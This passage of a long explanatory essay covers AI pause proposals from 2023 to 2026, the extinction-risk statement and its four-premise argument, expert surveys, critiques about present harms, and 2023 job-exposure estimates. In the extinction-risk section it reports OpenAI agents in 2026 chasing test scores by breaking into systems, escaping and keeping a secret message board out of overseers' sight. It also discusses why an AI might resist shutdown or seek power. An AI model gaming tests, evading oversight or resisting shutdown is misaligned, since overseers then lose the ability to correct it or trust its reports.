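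OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter called for, though it did not accept the request. In April Sam Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told senators it had no plans to start within six months. He also said OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues. The company had given no sign that the letter changed its schedule, and outsiders could not check its other training runs because it was secretive about compute.

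Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, was starting a rival AI company at the time. He registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date, and announced xAI publicly in July. In 2025, according to the findings of Sanders's data-centre bill, Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Founding a laboratory while calling for a pause gave critics an easy reason to doubt the motives behind the letter, though a person can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still compete while others do not.

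Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". On 21 September, the institute judged its letter mainly by the debate that followed, citing a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls in which Americans favoured a slowdown. It did not try to separate the letter's effect from that of GPT-4, which would have alarmed many people anyway.

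The signatories who added statements disagreed about how much had been achieved. Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, was relieved that governments were speeding up their work. Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI still did not exist. By then the institute was asking for lasting regulation, including licences to release powerful models, rather than another six-month pause.

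### A prohibition with two conditions

In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a different demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so.

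This reverses the burden of proof. The 2023 pause would have run for at least six months, after which someone would have had to argue for extending it. Under the Statement, development would stay illegal until its supporters had persuaded both scientists and the public, so continued disagreement among experts would keep the ban in force. The institute did not specify how large a majority of scientists would make a consensus, or whether the public would approve through a vote, a poll or legislation.

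The Statement was also less of a threat to companies' immediate plans. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post on the blog thezvi, argued that any reasonable version of the ban would have little effect on AI development for the next few years. People could therefore sign it without wanting to stop the next model. The early signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Wozniak, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Biden.

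The number of signatures is again uncertain. The count was 32,214 soon after the launch. In mid-2026 the Statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015. The website's figure is safer to cite because the site gives a source for some of the added names. It is still more than twice the number of checked signatures on the 2023 letter.

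### Companies ask for the means to slow down

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause developing new models or delay their release if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise to pause in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), arguing that a careful developer's pause could leave the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections, which is the same argument about laggards.

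Four months later Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon design its own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause too if developers could verify that others had stopped. It thought stopping alone would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead.

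Critics attributed Anthropic's call for a pause to commercial interests. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before the call. A company can profit from looking responsible, and a market leader can profit from a freeze that stops competitors from catching up. The danger could be real whatever the company's motives, but they are a good reason not to let companies write the terms of a pause.

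In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

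This modest request drew support that the 2023 letter had not. Nobody from OpenAI was reported to have signed in 2023, whereas 350 of its employees signed this time, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei signed too, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By a count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's company was notably absent. Nate Soares, who had signed the 2023 letter, thought the new one still played down the danger. He considered its opening remark that a better future is "not guaranteed" too mild for a technology that might destroy civilisation.

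### The data-centre bill

In March 2026, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed a bill that would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres rather than regulate models. The bill defines these centres as sites that develop or run AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

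Companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, and better methods would keep making those models stronger. The bill would therefore slow the growth of computing power without limiting what models can do. Its great advantage over the 2023 letter is that inspectors can see a building site. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, though the draft has no fines or prison terms for breaking the moratorium.

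Before the moratorium could be lifted, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public. It would also have to pass laws ensuring that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and that local communities can reject them. One of these laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Like the 2023 letter, which Sanders quotes at length in the findings, the bill combines several fears. But in the bill each fear adds a condition for lifting the moratorium, so a voter who worries only about runaway AI would also have to wait for agreement on union jobs and utility bills.

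The sponsors tried to answer the objection about foreign rivals with a provision that would require the commerce secretary to block exports of chips for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. Since the United States does not yet have those laws either, the export ban would at first hit most allies as well as China. It would not stop a country that makes its own chips.

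Gizmodo thought the bill had little chance under President Trump, whose administration had been trying to limit state regulation of AI. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) recorded no progress after 25 March, the day Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate. Outside Washington, however, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November midterm elections, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

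### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced a second bill on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. OpenAI released Astra the same day, less than a month after holding the model back because of its hacking abilities.

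The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI until a new federal agency had started work and set up rules and reviews for new models. The pause could end without anyone showing that advanced AI was safe. A quick and lenient agency could end it within months, while a hostile Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the agency.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people at many tasks is a much lower bar than the one in the institute's Statement, which describes superintelligence as outperforming everyone at nearly all tasks. Read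 literally, the bill might ban models already on sale, in which case the agency would have to supervise their destruction. If the sponsors want to ban only future systems, they need a narrower definition.

The table compares the two bills with the institute's two appeals.

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What lifts it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Unclear; the institute later said protocols that make models safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Companies themselves, or governments if companies do not agree |
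| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States | Until Congress acts | Laws on product approval, jobs, shared wealth and data centres, one of which explicitly ends the moratorium | The energy secretary; the commerce secretary for chip exports |
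| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence; temporarily for advanced AI | For advanced AI, a working agency with rules and model reviews; for superintelligence, nothing | A new cabinet-level agency, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies |

As the proposals moved from open letters into bills, they became more precise about enforcement but still did not clearly define what to stop. "Advanced" AI in the 2026 bill is no clearer than "more powerful than GPT-4" was in 2023. Both bills would directly bind only the United States. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but future negotiators would still have to resolve the prisoner's dilemma.

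On 2 December 2026 Sanders gave a Senate speech calling AI a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect, since only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the ban bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and can decide which bills get a vote. At least one member of the new Senate, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, has backed similar proposals, according to Curi (2026) in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

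## The warning that AI could cause human extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included the heads of three companies competing to build such systems, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier.

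### A danger without a request

More than 350 people signed at first. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so it avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

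Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, deliberately kept the statement to 22 words. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The centre first showed the text to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton, and it then spread to the AI companies. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The statement was meant to "open up discussion", according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

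The statement specified no action. Making extinction risk a "global priority" could mean a pause, a licensing system, more money for safety research, or a careful company trying to build advanced AI before others did. The statement also gave no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign honestly. Altman could sign it without changing anything at OpenAI, whereas complying with the pause letter would have required the company to give up control of its own schedule. The week before, he and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading companies and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, neither of which would have stopped OpenAI's next training run.

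Hinton had announced on 1 May, before signing the warning, that he was leaving Google after more than ten years so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He had worked on neural networks, the kind of system behind LLMs, since 1972. He told Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, that part of him now regretted his life's work. For years he had thought that language models handled language less well than people do, but the larger systems of 2022 changed his mind. He said that what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

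Hinton's best-known remark that day was that he found it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using AI for harm. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors while he worked at Google. But he did want researchers to slow down until they understood the risks better, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* notes that he also said on Twitter that Google had acted responsibly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his later estimate of a 50% chance that humanity loses control of superintelligent AI and dies out.

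### The argument in four premises

The usual argument for that kind of extinction runs as follows:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability.
2. Their goals may differ from ours.
3. Such systems would resist or evade correction.
4. We may not get a second try.

According to this argument, a machine could cause human extinction without hating people. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a machine could use human bodies, and the things people need to stay alive, as resources for other purposes. Altman made the same point in a 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that the more likely danger was a machine that "doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes out humanity while pursuing another goal.

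In 2023 the first premise was the easiest to doubt. A language model predicts the next word, and people overrate anything that writes fluently. The linguist Emily Bender told Thorbecke, in *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here*, that we make sense of language "by imagining a mind behind it". AI researchers also expected a long wait. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that AI would be able to replicate a good machine-learning paper in about 12 years.

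Those dates now look late, at least for research. In the April 2026 experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents far outscored two human researchers, though the experiment covered only one problem that was easy to score and tells us little about work in the physical world. The extinction argument may not require AI to surpass humans in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the possibility that AI could cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. A system that excelled only at designing diseases might be able to do so.

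The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an AI system could have goals its developers dislike, even though they choose what to reward, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Developers can reward only what somebody has thought to measure. When Grace and colleagues put this argument to researchers, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

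The break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 closely fit Russell's description. OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skill, but the agents pursued the test score. This is good evidence that a capable system can pursue a target in ways its developers never intended. It is weaker evidence for the second premise as a whole, because the agents may have had no goal beyond the test, and the extinction argument depends on a mismatch between the system's goals and its developers' that lasts through long plans and new situations.

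On the third premise, sceptics point out that animals evolved to fear death and programs did not. People can also switch off the computers a program runs on. But a system with a long task has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it fears nothing, since it can't finish the task once it is off. It has a similar reason to seek money, computing power and secrecy, which help with almost any task. Researchers were less sure about this step than about others. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely some of the best AI systems of 2043 were to have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer was below 50%.

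The agents' escape and their secret message board show that current systems can evade oversight. It is unclear whether they would also resist correction, because OpenAI was able to halt parts of its training once it found out.

The fourth premise separates AI from aircraft or medicines, where engineers learn from disasters. Many forecasters doubt it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act well before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. One reply, from Yudkowsky, is that nobody survives the failure that matters. Another is that a system clever enough to deceive people by behaving well until it can win gives no warning, so the accidents people do see may come only from systems too weak to hide.

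In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and Omaar thought that halting physics over such a fear would have been misguided. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because physicists could check their theory against cosmic rays, which have hit the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm, while there is no similar record for machines cleverer than people.

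So far, warnings have produced reactions. OpenAI paused some training after the break-ins. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. These reactions are evidence against the fourth premise for systems at today's level. But OpenAI held Astra back for less than a month, so a reaction may not last long.

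Because the argument needs all four premises, small disagreements about each one grow into large disagreements about the conclusion. The probability of extinction by this route is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the probability of one premise, given that the earlier ones hold. Somebody who gives every premise 90% arrives at about 66%. At 50% each the answer is about 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%, some 400 times lower than the first. None of these people need be unreasonable, and none can point to data that would settle the matter.

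The formula covers only one route to extinction. Omaar lists two others. A state or terrorist group could use AI to kill on a huge scale, or AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers, for instance by working out how an enemy would retaliate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who describe a slower route in which humans gradually lose control of the economy, government and culture. Someone who rejects the third premise can still worry about any of these.

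### What AI researchers believed in 2023, and since

Journalists and politicians have often cited a 5% chance of extinction as the view of AI researchers. The figure comes from the October 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered each person $50, and 15% replied. They randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

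| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

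The answers are not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, but the people asked about it gave a median estimate twice as high. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates gave estimates almost a million times apart depending on whether the question included examples of unlikely events. The 5% figure shows that many researchers took the danger seriously, but it is much too unreliable to use in a calculation.

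Critics often say that people worried about AI were more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts, which ran it, gives a good reply in its *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This answers the complaint but reveals another weakness, since people who had hardly considered the question gave the same estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

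The survey does not clearly support a pause either. About 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful, 38% said faster progress, and 27% said the current speed.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

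That is a lower threshold than extinction, so the 2026 panel seems somewhat less worried than the researchers of 2023. The comparison is loose because the panels differ and the 2023 question, unlike the 2026 one, also counted a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But it counts outcomes far short of extinction as catastrophic, including $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50% to a version of the 2023 question, but these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models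 and got a median of 10%, with far less disagreement than among people. The models had probably learned the number from writing about surveys like these, so their answers are not independent evidence.

### Was it self-promotion?

On the day the extinction statement came out, critics called it an advertisement. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), described it as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to a man in a bar who shouts "hold me back!" but doesn't much want to fight.

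The charge comes in two versions. The first is that the warnings help sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be extremely powerful, so investors and customers should want it. Brian Merchant, a columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a chief executive like Altman. The second is that the warnings help AI companies influence regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that Facebook had asked for regulation and then got a say when the laws were written. Bender thought the executives were telling regulators that only they understood the danger well enough to contain it.

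The sales version does not easily explain why Meta's leaders did not sign the warning, since they stood to gain as much as anyone from making AI sound powerful. The regulatory version explains their absence better. Meta shared its models more freely than its competitors did, and a licensing system of the kind Altman wanted would have threatened that.

Bender also asked, if the executives believed this, "then why not just stop?" They could answer that a company that stopped alone would give the lead to a less careful one. This answer is coherent, but an insincere company would give it too, so it doesn't prove what they believed. Their public estimates don't prove it either, because such statements are easy to make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes one from Amodei, who put the chance that something goes "really quite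 catastrophically wrong" at 10–25%.

Warnings are better evidence of sincere concern when the people making them gave something up or took a risk. Hinton gave up his job. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, reported in Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight*, which warned of extinction and complained that the companies lacked effective oversight. The companies' marketing departments probably would not have approved it. Altman's 2015 blog post suggests that he thought AI could cause human extinction before he had a chatbot to sell, though he was soon raising money for a laboratory founded to make AI safe.

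Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman that May, told Thorbecke that some executives were probably "genuinely worried about what they have unleashed" while others wanted to change the subject. That seems about right. The executives' motives affect how far to trust their word, but the four premises do not depend on it. Even a reader who discounted every signature from a company would still have to explain why Bengio, Russell and Hinton signed.

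### Did it draw attention away from present harms?

The more serious criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, worried that stories about superintelligence distracted from more pressing problems. The best-known statement of this criticism in 2023 was DAIR's reply to the pause letter. DAIR published the reply on 31 March and circulated it again on the day of the extinction statement.

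In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to a letter that cited their 2021 paper on language models. They named three present harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build their products, synthetic text and images spread bias and pollute the information people rely on, and a few people gain power in ways that harm everyone else. They blamed the neglect of these harms on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among our most important moral duties.

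They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". People who think of a chatbot as a mind may hold it responsible for what it does, instead of the company that built it. The four researchers wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate. They wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants under automated surveillance, to have a say. They rejected the premise that society must adapt to whatever the companies build, and saw the speed of the race as a business decision that governments can change.

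Their claim that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" is unfair. The letter had asked for ways to identify synthetic content, which they also endorsed, and for liability when AI causes harm. Their point about responsibility is harder to answer, because although OpenAI's agents carried out the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI built them, set the test and failed to notice the message board.

Haven (2023) took the objection to the Senate in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*. Haven ran Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and spoke on 6 December at a closed forum on doomsday scenarios. The statement lists documented harms, including racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. Haven argued that hypothetical threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable", and that lawmakers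 who tried to prevent nuclear war had known exactly what a nuclear weapon does, while nobody had comparable evidence about AI.

Haven called extinction "to be sure, a risk", but proposed passing laws on present harms first because the same laws would help with later ones. Compulsory testing would show whether a model discriminates and whether it can help to design a poison. A legal right to refuse an unsafe system would cover both kinds of harm.

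"Unfalsifiable" was too strong, though, and the proposal to begin with testing has held up much better. No experiment can test extinction itself, but people can test whether a system evades oversight or attacks computers without instructions, and Haven's own example of the poisons depends on such tests. Haven also assigned to "the realm of thought experiments" a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Less than three years later, AI agents were breaking into companies' systems. They did not attack a power grid, but the scenario had become much less hypothetical.

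Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. All participants then rated different risks.

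The extinction headlines raised people's belief in AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group, with the adjusted p-value in brackets. The p-value is roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of comparisons.

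| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

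Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Calculating from the published figures, the true effect on that rating in the third experiment was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 on a ten-point scale, so there could have been a slight distraction effect but probably not a large one. People in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

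The experiments measured opinions a few minutes after a single reading. By 2024 all the participants, including the control group, had lived through a year of stories about AI killing people, and showing them five more headlines would not reveal any distraction those stories had already caused. Participants also rated each concern separately, so they could report more worry about extinction without reporting less about anything else.

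A congressional committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software, even if its members care as much about bias as before. Senators also hear from company heads, lobbyists and voters for months, and rely on advisers, some of them paid by outside donors. A survey of the public can't reproduce these conditions. Talk of extinction could have taken up time in Congress without changing any member's opinion of present harms, or it could have drawn in members who then wrote bills about deepfakes and discrimination. Only the hearings and bills themselves can show which happened.

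## How the job-loss figures of 2023 were calculated

Two estimates dominated the argument about jobs in 2023. On 17 March, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by LLMs. On 26 March, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses, though many people read both that way.

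### Exposure and displacement

Both figures measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement means workers lose jobs, or employers don't hire them, because AI does the work. Exposure leads to displacement only if employers adopt AI, it works as well in practice as in theory, and they employ fewer people because it saves time.

Suppose an agency employs ten translators and buys a tool that cuts the time each document takes by 30%. If customers order the same number of documents as before, seven translators can do the work and three jobs disappear. But the agency may lower its prices and attract more orders. If the tool cuts the time per document by a share s, the agency needs the same number of workers when its output grows by a factor of

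1 / (1 − s)

When s is 0.3, the factor is 1.43, so orders would have to rise 43% to keep all ten jobs. If orders doubled, the agency would need 14 translators. The translators' exposure is the same whether three of them lose their jobs or the agency hires four more.

### *GPTs are GPTs*

The OpenAI and Pennsylvania paper is titled *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The first GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT. The second stands for "general-purpose technology", which spreads through the whole economy, as the steam engine did. The paper starts from O\*NET, a database of 1,016 American occupations. It lists 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities that several occupations may share.

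For each task or activity, the labellers asked whether a worker of average skill could finish it in half the time or less with an LLM. The quality had to stay the same, meaning that the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The labellers had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year. Eloundou and colleagues admitted that the threshold of one half was "somewhat arbitrary", but it was easy to apply.

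| Label | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An LLM would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | Cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot alone could halve the time | Translating a text |
| E2 | A chatbot could not halve the time alone, but software built on it could | Prescribing allergy medicine |

A separate label covered tasks that need a system able to handle images, and the researchers counted these tasks as E2. The prescription task counts as exposed even though it still requires a doctor, which shows how different exposure is from displacement. According to the instructions, the model could suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a person had to make the final decision.

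The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, labelled the activities that clearly needed physical work. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest, along with some of the individual tasks. An early version of GPT-4 then labelled every task separately. The human labellers knew the models well but mostly did not do the jobs they were judging, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the results.

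The human labellers and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chatbot alone could halve the time a task takes for 81% of tasks. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because each put roughly 15% of tasks in this group, and two labellers who each picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It rose to 0.65 when tasks that needed extra software also counted as exposed.

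Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels into three measures. Alpha (α) is the share of tasks labelled E1. Beta (β) is alpha plus half the share labelled E2, because somebody must first invest in the extra software. Zeta (ζ) is alpha plus the whole E2 share. For example, an imaginary grants officer at a charity has 20 equally important tasks. Four are E1, such as drafting letters to applicants. Ten are E2, such as searching the charity's files for an applicant's past reports. Six are E0, such as visiting the projects the charity funds.

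| Measure | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| α | 4 ÷ 20 | 20% |
| β | (4 + 5) ÷ 20 | 45% |
| ζ | (4 + 10) ÷ 20 | 70% |

The grants officer is among the workers with more than half their tasks exposed under ζ, but not under α or β. Even 70% exposure may save only a fairly modest amount of time. If each task takes two hours of a 40-hour week, halving the time for the 14 exposed tasks saves 14 hours, or 35% of the week. The true saving could be larger, because a task counts as exposed only if the time it takes can be cut by at least half.

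The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. According to the human labels, 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49% did when the researchers fully counted software that companies might build later. The best-known figures use β. On that measure, 80% of workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. *GPTs are GPTs* included both figures in its abstract when it was first published in March. The later version, published in *Science*, gives the share of jobs with more than half their tasks affected as 1.8% with a simple chatbot and just over 46% with added software.

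Interpreters, survey researchers and writers were among the most exposed workers. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, no task was exposed on any measure. Exposure generally rose with pay, whereas earlier automation had mostly hit routine work. Some results for individual occupations were odd. Barbers, for example, were rated as fairly exposed because the method largely ignored how much each task matters to the job. GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed on the ζ measure, while the human labellers rated 15 that way.

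Even on this data, few jobs seem fully automatable. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, later used the same task ratings to estimate that AI could do only about 1% of jobs entirely, without significant human oversight. For 29% of jobs, it found no potential for AI to replace workers.

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when companies would adopt LLMs, or whether the models would help workers or replace them. But they expected the economic effects to keep growing "even if we halt the development of new capabilities today", which is another reason to doubt that the proposed pause would have protected jobs.

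### Goldman Sachs and the 300 million

The Goldman Sachs figure comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, in which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated what generative AI would do if it "delivers on its promised capabilities". They also started from O\*NET, but did not ask how much time AI would save on each task. Their calculation went as follows:

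1. O\*NET sorts work into 39 types of activity. The economists classed 13 of them as open to automation by AI, including getting information, analysing data and doing administrative work.
2. O\*NET also rates the difficulty of these activities on a seven-point scale. The economists assumed that AI could manage anything up to level 4, such as completing tax forms for a small business, but not a level 6 task such as running employee benefits at a large company.
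3. For each of more than 900 American occupations, they averaged over the essential tasks, weighted by importance and complexity, to estimate the share of the workload that AI could replace. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work.
4. About two-thirds of occupations had some exposure. In most of these, AI could replace between 25% and 50% of the workload.
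5. Weighting each occupation by the number of people in it, they found that AI could automate a quarter of current work in the United States. A similar exercise gave 24% for the euro area.
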